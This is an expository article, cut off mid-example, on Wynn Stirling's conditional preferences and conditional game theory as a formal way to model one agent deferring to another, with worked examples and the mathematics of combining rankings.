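# Conditional preferences as a way to specify deference to other agents

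## What deference is and why fixed preferences represent it awkwardly

An agent defers to another when it gives way, wholly or in part, because of what the other wants. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. For example, someone who would rather meet on Monday defers to a colleague by agreeing to Thursday because the colleague wants Thursday. Conditional preferences are a formal way to specify deference. The agent has several rankings of the possible outcomes instead of one, with a ranking for each outcome that the other agent might want most, so a designer or modeller can specify when the agent gives way and how far. Wynn Stirling, an electrical engineer at Brigham Young University in Utah, developed the idea with several co-authors from about 2001, first for artificial agents that must cooperate and later for human groups.

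Deference in this sense is a response to what others want rather than to what they do. A driver who keeps to the left because everybody else does is responding to their choices, and need not care which side they would have preferred. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can easily represent the driver's case. It can represent deference only indirectly, and the dispute over conditional preferences is largely about whether this indirectness matters.

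### Rankings, utilities and games

A preference ordering is an agent's ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, with ties allowed, such as tea first, then coffee and cocoa tied for second. A utility function represents this ranking by assigning larger numbers to better outcomes. The numbers may represent only the order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent an agent's ranking of three bundles of goods as well as 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 do.

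A game in normal form consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and each player's utility for every combination of actions. With two players it fits in a table. In the best-known case, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police offer a deal to each of two robbers. A robber who confesses while the partner refuses goes free, and the partner serves ten years. If both confess, both serve five years; if both refuse, both serve two on a lesser charge. With 4 for freedom, 3 for two years, 2 for five and 0 for ten, the table looks like this (Player I's utility comes first in each cell):

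| | II confesses | II refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **I confesses** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **I refuses** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only its own action. The only equilibrium in this game is for both players to confess, since a player who switched to refusing would drop from 2 to 0. Both players would prefer that both refuse, but then either could get 4 by confessing.

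### One ranking, settled in advance

Each player brings a single ranking to such a game. Stirling and Felin (2013), in *Game Theory, Conditional Preferences, and Social Influence*, call such preferences categorical, meaning that they belong to an individual, hold unconditionally and do not change. They trace the assumption to leading post-war economists such as Kenneth Arrow, who assumed in 1951 that each person has "a definite ordering of all conceivable social states", based on whatever standards that person thinks relevant. The ranking need not be selfish, but it must be complete before play begins.

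Milton Friedman wrote in 1961 that economists trace the consequences of people's wants, while the formation of wants is "the province of the psychologist". John Harsanyi drew the conclusion for games in 1977. He argued that since the payoffs already contain every value and objective a player has, the analyst must treat each player as having "only one interest in the game", its own payoff. Whatever one agent feels about another must therefore enter its preference ranking before the game starts, and it is represented there in the same way as a taste for coffee. Its origin then has no bearing on how the game should go.

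Treating preferences as fixed is a sensible simplification for many purposes. Ross, Stirling and Tummolini (2024) want to relax it in *Modeling Norm-Governed Communities with Conditional Games*, though they grant that fixed utilities serve economists well when the question is how a change in incentives shifts behaviour under rules that everyone knows. But Arrow argued in 1986 that the useful implications of individual rationality come from combining it with other conditions, such as competition and complete markets, and that where those conditions fail, a person's view of how rational other people are becomes part of that person's own rationality.

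### Writing deference into a fixed utility

Suppose agent B is to defer to agent A. Under categorical preferences a modeller usually does one of two things. The blunt method is to throw out B's utility and put A's in its place. B then ranks every outcome as A does, and nothing remains of what B wanted. The milder method adds a share of A's utility to B's own:

v_B(x) = u_B(x) + w · u_A(x)

Here x is an outcome, u_A and u_B are the two agents' original utilities, v_B is B's new utility, and the weight w sets how much A's satisfaction counts for B. The sum makes sense only if the utilities measure how much better one outcome is than another, on a scale that the two agents share, so a ranking of outcomes is not enough for this method.

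Both methods change what players do. Suppose the numbers in the robbers' table are amounts. If each robber adopts the other's utility outright, refusing is better for each whatever the other does, so both refuse. With the weighted sum, a robber whose partner refuses gets 3 + 3w from refusing and 4 from confessing, so refusing is better if w exceeds 1/3. If the partner confesses, refusing yields 4w and confessing yields 2 + 2w, so refusing is better only if w exceeds 1. For weights between 1/3 and 1, both refusing and both confessing are equilibria, so the better outcome, in which both refuse, is possible but not guaranteed.

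Stirling and Moon, in *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation* (2001), conceded that an agent can suppress its own wishes by redefining its utilities, but objected that doing so is "little more than a device to trick individual rationality" into a response that looks unselfish. In their view, the agent still only maximises its own utility, and its cooperation and altruism are imitations within a framework better suited to competition. Stirling and Felin later described this as a paradox in which an agent has purely selfish reasons for acting unselfishly.

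Stirling and Moon cite in support Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who wrote in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions* that game theory looks partly like sociology, yet "does not include any sociological assumptions", and that it may be too much to ask anyone to derive sociology from individual rationality alone. Stirling's *Conditional Game Theory* (2011) quotes more of the passage, including the observation that group rationality is neither a postulate of the theory nor, apparently, a consequence of individual rationality. The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates this, because two rational players reach an outcome that both rank below another. But the passage is about groups, and it gives no reason to think that a utility function cannot represent one agent's regard for another.

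Orthodox game theorists reply that the complaint misreads the word "utility". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a utility function represents everything a player cares about, "which may be anything at all". Even two selfless saints can be in a Prisoner's Dilemma if one wants to feed the children of Calcutta, the other wants to feed the children of Bogotá, and an aid agency's donation rules put those aims in conflict. If the two robbers care about each other, their payoffs must reflect that. The economist Ken Binmore used this argument against critics who wanted players to reason as a team. If both players' payoffs from mutual cooperation are raised far enough, the table becomes a different game with two equilibria. Binmore concludes that the Prisoner's Dilemma was the wrong model of those players.

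The reply answers the charge of trickery. Utility in this technical sense records how an agent ranks outcomes, and a generous agent that maximises it is not secretly selfish. The reply does less well against a complaint about specification. The sum v_B is correct for one particular u_A. If A changes its mind, B's ranking is out of date, and nobody can tell from the final numbers which part came from B and which from A. This is a bigger problem for an engineer than for an economist, who observes people and can estimate the ranking again. As Stirling stressed in 2011, a model used to build an artificial agent determines what the agent does. The model therefore has to represent the social relationships explicitly.

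Adding more to the payoffs does not remove this difficulty. Behavioural economists such as Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt have built models in which players care about fairness as well as their own gain, but Stirling and Felin point out that the payoffs in such models are still mostly categorical. A modeller could keep the formula for v_B and fill in u_A later. The formula then represents a family of rankings, one for each utility A might have, which is already close to a conditional preference, though a rather rigid one.

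### The manager and the employee

Stirling and Felin introduce the idea with an example of a manager and an employee who each have two possible actions, which makes four joint outcomes. The manager ranks the four outright. The employee's priorities depend on the manager's, so the employee ranks the outcomes separately for each outcome the manager might most want. The employee can prepare all four rankings without knowing what the manager wants.

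Suppose the manager sets a product's release for spring or autumn, and the employee spends the months before it on testing or advertising. One employee's rankings might be as follows.

| If the manager most wants | the employee ranks the outcomes, best first |
|---|---|
| spring, testing | spring and testing; autumn and testing; spring and advertising; autumn and advertising |
| spring, advertising | spring and testing; spring and advertising; autumn and testing; autumn and advertising |
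| autumn, testing | autumn and testing; spring and testing; autumn and advertising; spring and advertising |
| autumn, advertising | autumn and advertising; autumn and testing; spring and advertising; spring and testing |

This employee defers completely to a manager who wants an autumn release with advertising. If the manager wants a spring release with advertising, the employee defers only partly, accepting the early date but still putting testing first, perhaps for fear of releasing something that does not work. The manager's favourite, which is last in the third row, rises to second place. A weighted share of the manager's utility could reproduce all four rankings, but someone would first have to supply the manager's utility for every outcome under every hypothesis, whereas using the employee's table requires knowing only the manager's favourite.

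Stirling and Moon had already made the central claim for structures of this kind in 2001. They wrote that one agent can give weight to another's interests without having "to abandon its own interests in deference to" the other, and that it controls how far it compromises by adjusting the weights. The claim holds by construction, because whoever writes the rankings can choose how much they depend on the manager's preferences. Putting the manager's favourite at the top of every row makes the employee always want what the manager wants most. Using the same ranking in every row produces a categorical preference, and the rankings can also fall anywhere between these two extremes.

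An orthodox theorist can still redescribe the outcomes so that they include the manager's wish. "Spring release with testing, as the manager wanted" then counts as a different outcome from "spring release with testing, against the manager's wish for autumn", and one fixed ranking covers every case. But the list grows from four outcomes to sixteen, and the employee now has to compare items across cases, for example by deciding whether a tested spring release under a manager who wanted one is better or worse than an advertised autumn release under a manager who wanted that. The four separate rankings require no such comparison. So far, the argument for conditional preferences is that they are economical and easy to read, and this does not show that fixed preferences cannot express deference.

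A different argument starts from how people form preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Hofmeyr and Ross (2019), *Team Agency and Conditional Games*, in which a chairperson wants to know whether a cautious board would back a risky hostile takeover. The chairperson can e-mail each member a week ahead or raise the question without warning at the meeting. Most people would expect the two procedures to give different results, partly because members who get the e-mail have time to settle on a position before they learn what the others think. This is only a thought experiment, but it is plausible. If some members form their preferences only as they hear their colleagues, they do not yet have the rankings that a modeller would write down for them beforehand.

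### From satisficing to social norms

The 2001 paper grew out of work on a different problem. In 1980 the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that an inquirer judge a hypothesis separately on how probable it is and how informative it would be to reject it. Stirling and Michael Goodrich published an article on "satisficing games" in 1999, and Stirling and Moon then applied a version of Levi's scheme to negotiation. An agent in this theory accepts every option whose benefits are at least a set multiple of its drawbacks, and both may depend on what other agents prefer. Stirling's book *Satisficing Games and Decision Making* followed in 2003.

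By 2011 Stirling was using a single utility for each agent, conditional on what others want, in an approach called conditional game theory. The conference paper of that year set out the principles, and *Theory of Conditional Games* (Stirling 2012) developed them at book length. The intended use was still in engineering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stirling had in mind an AI system with distributed control, whose parts need their own utility functions if the system is to be more than a central program calling subroutines. Such a system risks gridlock or contradictory policies, like a divided legislature.

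Stirling and Teppo Felin wrote their 2013 article for social scientists. Its worked example was a bargaining game in which people often reject unfair offers. In *Theory of Social Choice on Networks* (2016), Stirling applied the approach to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's rankings into one. In 2019 Andre Hofmeyr and Don Ross brought it into the philosophy of economics, arguing that it generalises team reasoning, Michael Bacharach's theory of players who ask what "we" should do.

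Until 2021, influence in conditional game theory (CGT) could run in only one direction, such as from manager to employee. Ross and Stirling removed that restriction that year. *Strategic Theory of Norms for Empirical Applications in Political Science* (Ross, Stirling and Tummolini, 2023) addresses social norms, and their work that year also added choice under uncertainty. Their 2024 article simulates a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common fund. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the version from 2021 onwards as in effect a new theory, "CGT 2.0", because it gives up a property that an engineer would probably have preferred to keep.

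## One ranking for each thing the other might want

The employee's four rankings in the release example are a conditional preference written out as a table. Stirling and his co-authors have published two formal definitions of such a table. In both, each row starts from a hypothesis about what another agent wants. The definitions differ in what the agents rank and in whether an agent must also compare options in different rows.

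### The two definitions

*Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents* (Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby, 2008) treats a conditional preference as an if-then statement. The "if" part, or antecedent, is the assumption that another agent likes one of its options at least as much as any other. The paper calls this assumption a "commitment" to the option, although the other agent has promised nothing. The "then" part, or consequent, is the first agent's ranking if the assumption is true.

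In their example, one agent chooses the model of a car, convertible or sedan, and another chooses the colour, red or green. The statement

convertible | red ≻ sedan | red

means that the first agent strictly prefers a convertible to a sedan if the second agent prefers red to green. The vertical bar stands for "given that the other agent wants". Statisticians use the same bar for conditional probability, and Stirling and Felin point out that the reasoning is similar. A doctor can say how likely a fever is if a patient has influenza, without knowing whether the patient has it. In the same way, a programmer can write every row of an agent's table before the agents meet.

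In the 2008 version, each agent ranks only its own options. The employee in the release example could rank testing and advertising for each date the manager might prefer, but could not rank the dates themselves. Stirling removed this restriction in 2011 by letting each agent rank joint outcomes. A conjecture for agent A is the outcome that A, by hypothesis, wants most. Agent B's conditional utility, u_B(x | a), is the number B assigns to outcome x given the conjecture a. If u_B(x | a) is greater than u_B(y | a), B prefers x to y on the hypothesis that A most wants a.

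When several agents influence B at once, the hypothesis is a joint conjecture, which names one favourite outcome for each of them. In Stirling's example, three people buy a car together. The first chooses the model, the second the manufacturer (domestic or foreign) and the third the colour. The first buyer might prefer a red foreign convertible to a green domestic sedan if the second buyer most wants that convertible, but reverse that order after learning that the third buyer most wants that sedan. There are eight possible cars, so the first buyer needs eight rankings to respond to one other person and 64 to respond to two.

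The condition specifies only the other agent's favourite outcome, so the employee responds in the same way to two managers who have the same favourite but disagree about everything else. *On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) instead represents a parent, whose choice affects a descendant, as a function that takes the descendant's complete ranking and returns the parent's own. This is more expressive but requires a much longer table, because four outcomes have 75 possible rankings if ties are allowed, and only four possible favourites.

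The meaning of "conjecture" has also shifted between papers. In 2011 it was the outcome that an agent most prefers. In 2013 Stirling and Felin described it as the outcome that an agent thinks should occur, for whatever reason. In Stirling and Tummolini's *Conditional Game Theory as a Model for Coordinated Decision Making* (2018), it is the outcome that an agent supposes will come about. These can be three different outcomes, as when someone wants to holiday in the south, thinks the family should go north because it went south last year, and expects to stay at home. The 2011 meaning fits deference best, since deferring is a response to what the other agent wants.

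### Comparing options under different hypotheses

The 2008 definition also allows comparisons between rows. Archibald and colleagues give the example

convertible | red ≻ sedan | green,

which means that the first agent prefers convertibles, given that the second agent prefers red, to sedans, given that the second agent prefers green. It is hard to think of a choice that would reveal this preference. The first agent picks a model and has no control over the second agent's taste, so it never gets to choose between the two situations. The statement does make sense as a judgement about which situation the first agent would rather be in. That judgement could matter if the agent could choose its partner, or could talk its partner into liking a different colour.

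Comparisons between rows bring back the burden of ranking all sixteen redescribed outcomes in a single list, as the orthodox theorist requires, which separate rankings seemed to avoid. Archibald and colleagues require a complete ranking only within each row, but they represent the whole table with one utility function, whose numbers must also match the agent's preferences between rows. Since any two numbers can be compared, an agent with such a function has in effect ranked all sixteen outcomes.

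They also require the numbers in each row to add up to 1, so that the mathematics of probability applies. This limits what comparisons between rows can express. Suppose the first agent enjoys dealing with people who like red, and therefore ranks both models higher in the red row than in the green row. Both numbers in the red row would have to be larger than their counterparts in the green row, which is impossible if the two rows have the same total. Stirling's 2011 definition avoids this problem because it compares outcomes only within a row. Such comparisons are enough to describe deference, which concerns what B would accept given what A wants.

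### A trip north or south

A small invented example will serve as an illustration. A and B are planning one trip together, and it can go north or south. B leans north, with an inclination of 0.7 for north and 0.3 for south. A deference weight d, between 0 and 1, sets how far B moves towards A's wish:

u_B(x | a) = (1 − d) · (B's inclination for x) + d · (1 if x is what A wants, otherwise 0)

With d = 0.5, north scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.85 if A wants north, and south scores 0.15. If A wants south, north scores 0.35 and south scores 0.65. This B prefers whatever A wants, but by a smaller margin when A wants south.

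A smaller d may not be enough to change B's mind. When A wants south, B puts south first only if

0.3(1 − d) + d > 0.7(1 − d).

Subtracting 0.3(1 − d) from both sides leaves d > 0.4(1 − d), or 1.4d > 0.4, so d must exceed 2/7 (about 0.29). Below that value, B still prefers north in both rows, but by a smaller margin when A wants south.

A stronger inclination raises the threshold. If B's inclination for north were 0.9, d would have to exceed 4/9. But the threshold never goes above one half, because A's favourite always receives at least d and no other option can receive more than 1 − d. With this formula, if d is above one half, B puts A's wish first however much it dislikes the result. A designer who wants an agent to give way on most things but refuse a few would have to use a different formula or write the rows one by one. The definitions permit both, because they only require each row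 to represent a ranking.

At d = 0.5, B cannot rank north and south until it learns something about A. Stirling describes such an agent as "in a state of suspense" about its own preferences. Stirling and Tummolini conclude that a conditional preference does not by itself give an agent enough information to choose. But at d = 0.2, B can choose without learning what A wants, because north scores 0.76 if A wants north and 0.56 if A wants south, so B prefers north either way. Archibald and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a preference that holds in every row also holds in the agent's overall ranking after the theory combines the tables.

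### What the size of the weight means

Every d above 2/7 gives B the same two rankings, with A's choice first in each. Weights of 0.3 and 0.9 therefore produce tables that differ only in the size of their numbers. The size matters in Stirling's theory, which combines tables by multiplying their numbers, but it is not obvious what the size measures.

Stirling assumed in 2011 that the numbers in a row are non-negative and add up to 1. He argued that this loses no generality, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the preferences unchanged. For the trip, that argument would erase most of the information in the weight d. If A wants south, a weight of 0.5 gives north 0.35 and south 0.65, while a weight of 0.9 gives 0.07 and 0.93. Both pairs add up to 1, and multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant turns one into the other, so on the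 usual understanding of utility they describe the same preference. Archibald and colleagues acknowledge that their utilities, unlike ordinary ones, depend on the scale and the zero point. The weight's meaning must then come from something else. An engineer can choose the weight as a setting and observe how the system behaves, but a social scientist who wants to measure it in people needs evidence beyond how they rank the options.

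Dziewulski and Woźny demonstrate the same sensitivity with two options, 0 and 1. The parent gains one unit from option 1 and adds the descendant's utility to this. The parent therefore prefers option 1 if the descendant prefers option 0 by half a unit, but prefers option 0 if the descendant prefers it by two units. The descendant's ranking is the same in both cases, so the parent's preference depends on a choice of numbers that the ranking does not settle. For this reason, they define altruism using only rankings and choices. One agent is more altruistic than another if the person affected always likes its choices at least as much as the other's. By this definition, B is equally altruistic with d = 0.3 and d = 0.9 on a trip with two destinations.

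### Kinds of deference

The main kinds of deference correspond to different patterns in B's table. For the trip, the table can list only the score for north, since south gets the remainder.

| B's attitude | North, if A wants north | North, if A wants south |
|---|---|---|
| No deference (d = 0) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Partial deference (d = 0.2) | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Partial deference (d = 0.5) | 0.85 | 0.35 |
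| Full deference (d = 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Contrariness | 0.35 | 0.85 |

*No deference* means that all rows are the same, so B has a categorical preference.

*Full deference* means that B puts A's favourite first in every row and that B's own inclination has no effect on the numbers. This is cruder than adopting A's entire ranking, as Dziewulski and Woźny's "conformist" parent does with the descendant's. A fully deferential B knows only A's favourite, so if there were a third destination, B would be indifferent between the two that A did not pick.

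*Partial deference* covers the cases in between, where A's wish raises an option in B's estimation but B's inclination still counts. With two destinations, only the scores can reveal it, because A's favourite either comes first or does not. With three, the ranking can reveal it too. Suppose B's inclination is 0.6 for north, 0.3 for west and 0.1 for south, and A wants south. At d = 0.2 the scores are 0.48 for north, 0.28 for south and 0.24 for west. South has risen from last place to second, much as the manager's favourite did in one row of the employee's table.

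*Deference on some matters only* means that B responds to part of what A wants, or responds differently depending on the subject. Stirling's example of three car buyers illustrates both. The second buyer cares only about the manufacturer, and takes into account which model and manufacturer the first buyer wants. Stirling gives this buyer the following conditional utilities.

| First buyer most wants | Domestic | Foreign |
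|---|---|---|
| domestic convertible | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| foreign convertible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| domestic sedan | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| foreign sedan | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the first buyer wants a sedan, the second buyer agrees about the manufacturer. If the first wants a domestic convertible, the second prefers a foreign car, and if the first wants a foreign convertible, the second has no preference. No single weight d could produce this table, because the second buyer's preference agrees with the first buyer's in some rows and opposes it in another.

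Restricting attention in this way also makes the tables shorter. If every buyer had views on all eight cars, and the third buyer responded to both of the others, the three would have to supply 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 numbers. In Stirling's simplified version they supply 4 + 8 + 8 = 20, which he notes is fewer than the 24 that three ordinary utility functions over eight cars would need. The comparison slightly favours his version, because the ordinary utility functions aren't restricted in the same way. If the second buyer cared only about the manufacturer and the third only about the colour, ordinary utility functions would need just 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 numbers. The twelve extra numbers in Stirling's version are needed to let the buyers respond to each other.

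*Contrariness* means that B values an option less because A wants it. The last row of the trip table uses the same formula with d = 0.5, but gives the weight to the destination that A does not want. This B goes south when A wants north, even though it leans north itself. Dziewulski and Woźny prove that an agent is altruistic, in their sense, exactly when it follows any preference that it shares with the other person. A B with d = 0, which merely ignores A, still passes this test because it goes north whenever both lean north. The contrary B fails because it goes south in that case.

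### What B keeps of its own

According to Stirling and Tummolini, conditional preferences let agents extend their interests to others "without surrendering individuality". In one sense this is true of any table of conditional preferences, because all of its rows belong to B. A's wish determines which row applies, but it cannot change what the row contains. If A switches from south to north, B uses a different row of the same table. B's table is therefore as fixed as an ordinary ranking, although Stirling and Tummolini call conditional preferences dynamic and ordinary ones static.

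B can have a fixed table of its own and still have no objective except for A to get its way. This happens when d = 1. B's inclination is multiplied by zero, so a B that loves the north and a B that dreads it have identical tables. On any given trip, B ranks the two destinations as it would under the blunt method of replacing its utility with A's. The difference is that B's table doesn't have to be replaced when A changes its mind.

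A stricter test asks what B would want if A had no preference. Dziewulski and Woźny call the ranking that an agent uses in such cases its core preferences, and interpret them as what the agent would want in isolation. They observe that a full conformist's core preferences are complete indifference. To apply this to the trip, suppose that A does not mind where they go. Under the 2008 wording both hypotheses are then true, since A likes each destination at least as much as the other. If B gives the two rows equal weight, north scores

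½[0.7(1 − d) + d] + ½[0.7(1 − d)] = 0.7 − 0.2d.

This is above one half for every d below 1 and exactly one half at d = 1, so B has an objective of its own in this stricter sense only when d is below 1. But B can have its own objective without ever acting on it against A. For any d between 2/7 and 1, B's liking for the north decides the matter only when A has little or no preference. Anyone who says that a deferential agent keeps its own objective should therefore also give the weight.

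### Giving way only when it helps

An agent can make sacrifices for another without deferring to it. Suppose B always ranks south first for A's sake, because most people like the south. B's ranking is then the same whatever A wants, so its preference is categorical. If A wants north, B gives up its own favourite for a result that neither of them likes.

Archibald and colleagues distinguish *categorical altruism*, a willingness to give up one's own interest in every case, from *conditional altruism*, in which an agent gives up its interest if, and only if, the other wants to make use of what it offers. They also describe a hostile counterpart, in which an agent accepts a loss to punish another, but only if the other wants to do something that provokes it. In their formula for conditional altruism, the first agent puts all its weight on one action if the second agent prefers a particular option,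 and on a different action otherwise. They add that if the second agent has no strong preference for that option, the first agent's preferences hardly change, so it need not "throw the game" to show it is willing to defer. In the trip example, any B with a weight above 2/7 is a conditional altruist, because it gives up north only when A wants south.

The same research group used the idea in air traffic control, under the name *situational altruism*. In *A Satisficing Approach to Aircraft Conflict Resolution*, Stirling, Archibald and colleagues (2008) consider a future in which aircraft may change their own flight paths in real time and must avoid each other without a central controller. An aircraft that leaves its preferred course to make room for another wastes time and fuel if the other was never going to use the room. Stirling and colleagues simulated aircraft that could change heading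 but not speed, and found that their method did well on both safety and performance. That result is for the whole method, so it does not show how much situational altruism contributed.

Archibald and colleagues also maintain that classical utilities cannot express conditional altruism, because such utilities depend on what the players do and not on what they prefer. This is true of a utility function over the original outcomes, since a single ranking of north and south cannot put south first only when A wants south. But a modeller can express conditional altruism by redescribing the outcomes to include A's wish, as the orthodox theorist did for the manager and the employee. The model therefore has to include A's wish somewhere, and a conditional preference is one way to do that.

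## How separate rankings are combined

Suppose that, on the trip north or south, B's deference weight is 0.5 and A's own utilities are 0.1 for north and 0.9 for south. Conditional game theory combines these utilities with B's table by taking each pair of conjectures, one for A and one for B, and multiplying A's utility for the first by B's conditional utility for the second. Each line below shows one pair.

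| A most wants | B most wants | Product | Concordant utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | north | 0.1 × 0.85 | 0.085 |
| north | south | 0.1 × 0.15 | 0.015 |
| south | north | 0.9 × 0.35 | 0.315 |
| south | south | 0.9 × 0.65 | 0.585 |

The concordant utility is a function that scores every combination of conjectures, with higher scores for combinations that involve less conflict in the group. B's overall utility for each direction is the sum of the scores on the lines where B most wants that direction. North gets 0.085 + 0.315 = 0.40 and south gets 0.60. These are B's ex post utilities, meaning its unconditional utilities after A's influence. B initially preferred north by 0.7 to 0.3, but it defers to A and now prefers south. A's ex post utilities are still 0.1 for north and 0.9 for south, because nobody influences A.

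If A preferred south less strongly, with utilities of 0.4 for north and 0.6 for south, B's ex post utility for north would be 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.55, so B would still prefer north. B defers to A's preference for south only if A's utility for north is below 0.3.

"Conflict" has an unusual meaning here. The line where A wants south and B wants north scores 0.315, while the line where both want north scores 0.085, because A hardly wants north. Hofmeyr and Ross give the example of a penalty shoot-out, where opposed wishes are the concordant ones because a goalkeeper who wanted the striker to score would spoil the game. The score is therefore closer to measuring how well a set of wishes fits these particular agents than how much the agents agree.

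### Five principles

Multiplying is not obviously the right way to combine preferences. Stirling defended it in 2011 with an aggregation theorem based on five principles.

*Conditioning* allows one agent's preferences to depend on another's. *Endogeny* requires any ordering for the group to come from its members' preferences and their influence on each other. This stops an outside planner from imposing a formula such as a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, which Stirling considers appropriate only when the members' preferences are independent. In mathematical terms, endogeny means that some function F produces the concordant utility from the utilities the agents supply:

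U(a, b) = F[u_A(a), u_B(b | a)]

*Consistency*, which Stirling and Felin call framing invariance, requires that if the same information can describe a group in more than one way, every description leads to the same concordant utility. *Monotonicity* means that if some members prefer one alternative and the rest are indifferent, the group must not prefer the other. F must therefore never fall when one of its inputs rises. *Acyclicity*, which the theory required until 2021, bans circular influence. It guarantees that at least one agent has a categorical preference, and Stirling adopted it to keep calculations manageable.

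### From regrouping to multiplication

The proof needs a third agent, C, whose preferences depend on both A's and B's. Take one conjecture for each agent, and let

x = u_A(a), y = u_B(b | a), z = u_C(c | a, b).

There are two ways to combine the three numbers. One is to combine A with B, which gives F(x, y), and then add C, which gives F(F(x, y), z). The other is to start with B and C, on the hypothesis that A wants a. This gives F(y, z), and adding A gives F(x, F(y, z)). Both calculations use the same information about the same group, so framing invariance requires them to agree:

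F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

This is the associativity equation. The physicist Richard Cox used it in 1946 to derive the rules of probability from simple requirements on degrees of belief. Cox showed that if F is smooth enough, every solution has the form

f(F(x, y)) = f(x) · f(y)

for some continuous function f that always rises or always falls. The simplest choice is f(x) = x, which turns the equation into F(x, y) = xy. This is the product rule, and it has the same form as the rule in probability theory that the chance of two events is the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first.

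Archibald and colleagues, who had proved an earlier version of the theorem, maintain that choosing f(x) = x loses no generality. But other choices of f lead to different rules. If f(x) = eˣ, then F(x, y) = x + y, so addition also satisfies the associativity equation, and it satisfies monotonicity too. Addition is excluded by a further assumption, that the concordant utilities must add up to 1 just as the individual utilities do. For the trip, addition would give 0.95, 0.25, 1.25 and 1.55, which add up to 4. Dividing each by 4 would restore the total to 1, but then the two ways of grouping three agents would no longer give the same result. The case for multiplication therefore depends on the requirement that utilities add up to 1 as much as on the five principles.

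### Influence networks

For larger groups, the theory uses an influence network, a diagram with an arrow from each agent to those whose preferences depend on that agent's. The agents with arrows pointing to B are B's parents. An agent without parents has a categorical preference. Repeated use of the product rule gives the chain rule:

U(a₁, …, aₙ) = u₁(a₁ | parents' conjectures) × … × uₙ(aₙ | parents' conjectures)

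In the example of the three car buyers, the buyer who chooses the model influences the other two, and the buyer who chooses the manufacturer influences the one who chooses the colour. In Stirling's tables, the model buyer gives a foreign convertible 0.4. If the model buyer wants that car, the manufacturer buyer gives a domestic car 0.5. If the model buyer wants a convertible and the manufacturer buyer wants a domestic car, the colour buyer gives green 0.9. The score for this combination is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. Adding up the scores for each colour across all combinations gives the colour buyer an ex post utility of 0.574 for green and 0.426 for red.

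Influence weakens along a chain of deference. Suppose that C has the same inclination for north (0.7) and deference weight (0.5) as B, but defers to B instead of A. When A's utility for north is 0.1, B's ex post utility is 0.40, so C's is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55. C still prefers north, although B no longer does, because A's utility has a weight of only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in C's.

An influence network has the same mathematics as a Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on each other. In the doctor's case, the arrow runs from influenza to fever, and an ex post utility corresponds to the overall probability of fever. That is the probability of having both fever and influenza plus the probability of having fever without influenza. An engineer can therefore calculate ex post utilities with existing methods for Bayesian networks. The calculation is much quicker if each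 agent has few parents.

### The comparison with weighted altruism

For any table, B's ex post utility for an outcome x is

u_B(x) = Σₐ u_A(a) · u_B(x | a),

where the sum runs over everything A might most want. With B's table fixed, this is always linear in A's utilities, because each of them appears only once in the sum, multiplied by a fixed number. Inserting the trip formula, and using the fact that A's utilities add up to 1, gives

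u_B(x) = (1 − d) · (B's inclination for x) + d · u_A(x).

With A at 0.1 for north, this is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40, as before. Dividing by 1 − d gives the usual weighted sum for modelling ordinary altruism, with w = d/(1 − d), which is exactly the formula that the conditional preference was supposed to improve on. A deference weight of one half gives w = 1, so A's utility counts as much as B's own.

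Stirling and Tummolini report that researchers on social influence have used models of this kind since the 1950s. In the basic version, a person's adjusted payoff is a weighted average of their own payoff and the payoffs of those who influence them. Stirling and Tummolini count it among the approaches that conditional preferences should replace, because it starts from categorical payoffs. In the trip example, replacing it doesn't change what anyone ends up wanting. With two outcomes, no table can improve on the weighted average, since any two rows produce a straight-line relation between A's utility for north and B's, with a negative weight if B is contrary.

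A full table can do more when there are at least three outcomes. Suppose that the trip could also go west, and that B refuses to warm to the south but will meet A halfway:

| If A wants | B's utility for north | for west | for south |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| west | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| south | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

If A gave all three options equal utility, B would rank north first, at 0.55, and west second, at 0.40. If A instead gives south 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, B's ex post utilities are 0.34 for north, 0.61 for west and 0.05 for south, so B chooses west. No weighted sum that starts from B's preference for north can produce this result, because A is indifferent between north and west, and adding a share of A's utility raises both equally and leaves north ahead. In the table, A's preference for south raises B's utility for west, as often happens in a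 compromise.

When an agent has two parents, one parent's influence can also depend on what the other wants. Suppose that A and B do not influence each other, and that C gives south a utility of 0.9 if both of them want it and 0.1 otherwise. A's wishes have no effect on C if B certainly wants north, but they can raise C's utility for south from 0.1 to 0.9 if B certainly wants south. In a weighted sum, A's wishes would have the same effect whatever B wanted.

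Ex post utilities are ordinary unconditional utilities, and any standard method of solving games applies to them. Stirling and Felin concede that if the theory ended there, it would be "nothing more than a prelude to classical game theory". They think it goes further because the concordant utility also yields a utility for the group.

### Reversing the influence

Framing invariance has a more demanding side. Stirling and Felin require that one could also describe the pair the other way round, with a categorical preference for B and a conditional preference for A, and get the same concordant utility. Bayes' rule, the formula for reversing a conditional probability, supplies the numbers. B's categorical utilities must be its ex post ones, 0.40 and 0.60. A's utility for north must then be

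- 0.085 / 0.40 = 0.2125 if B wants north
- 0.015 / 0.60 = 0.025 if B wants south.

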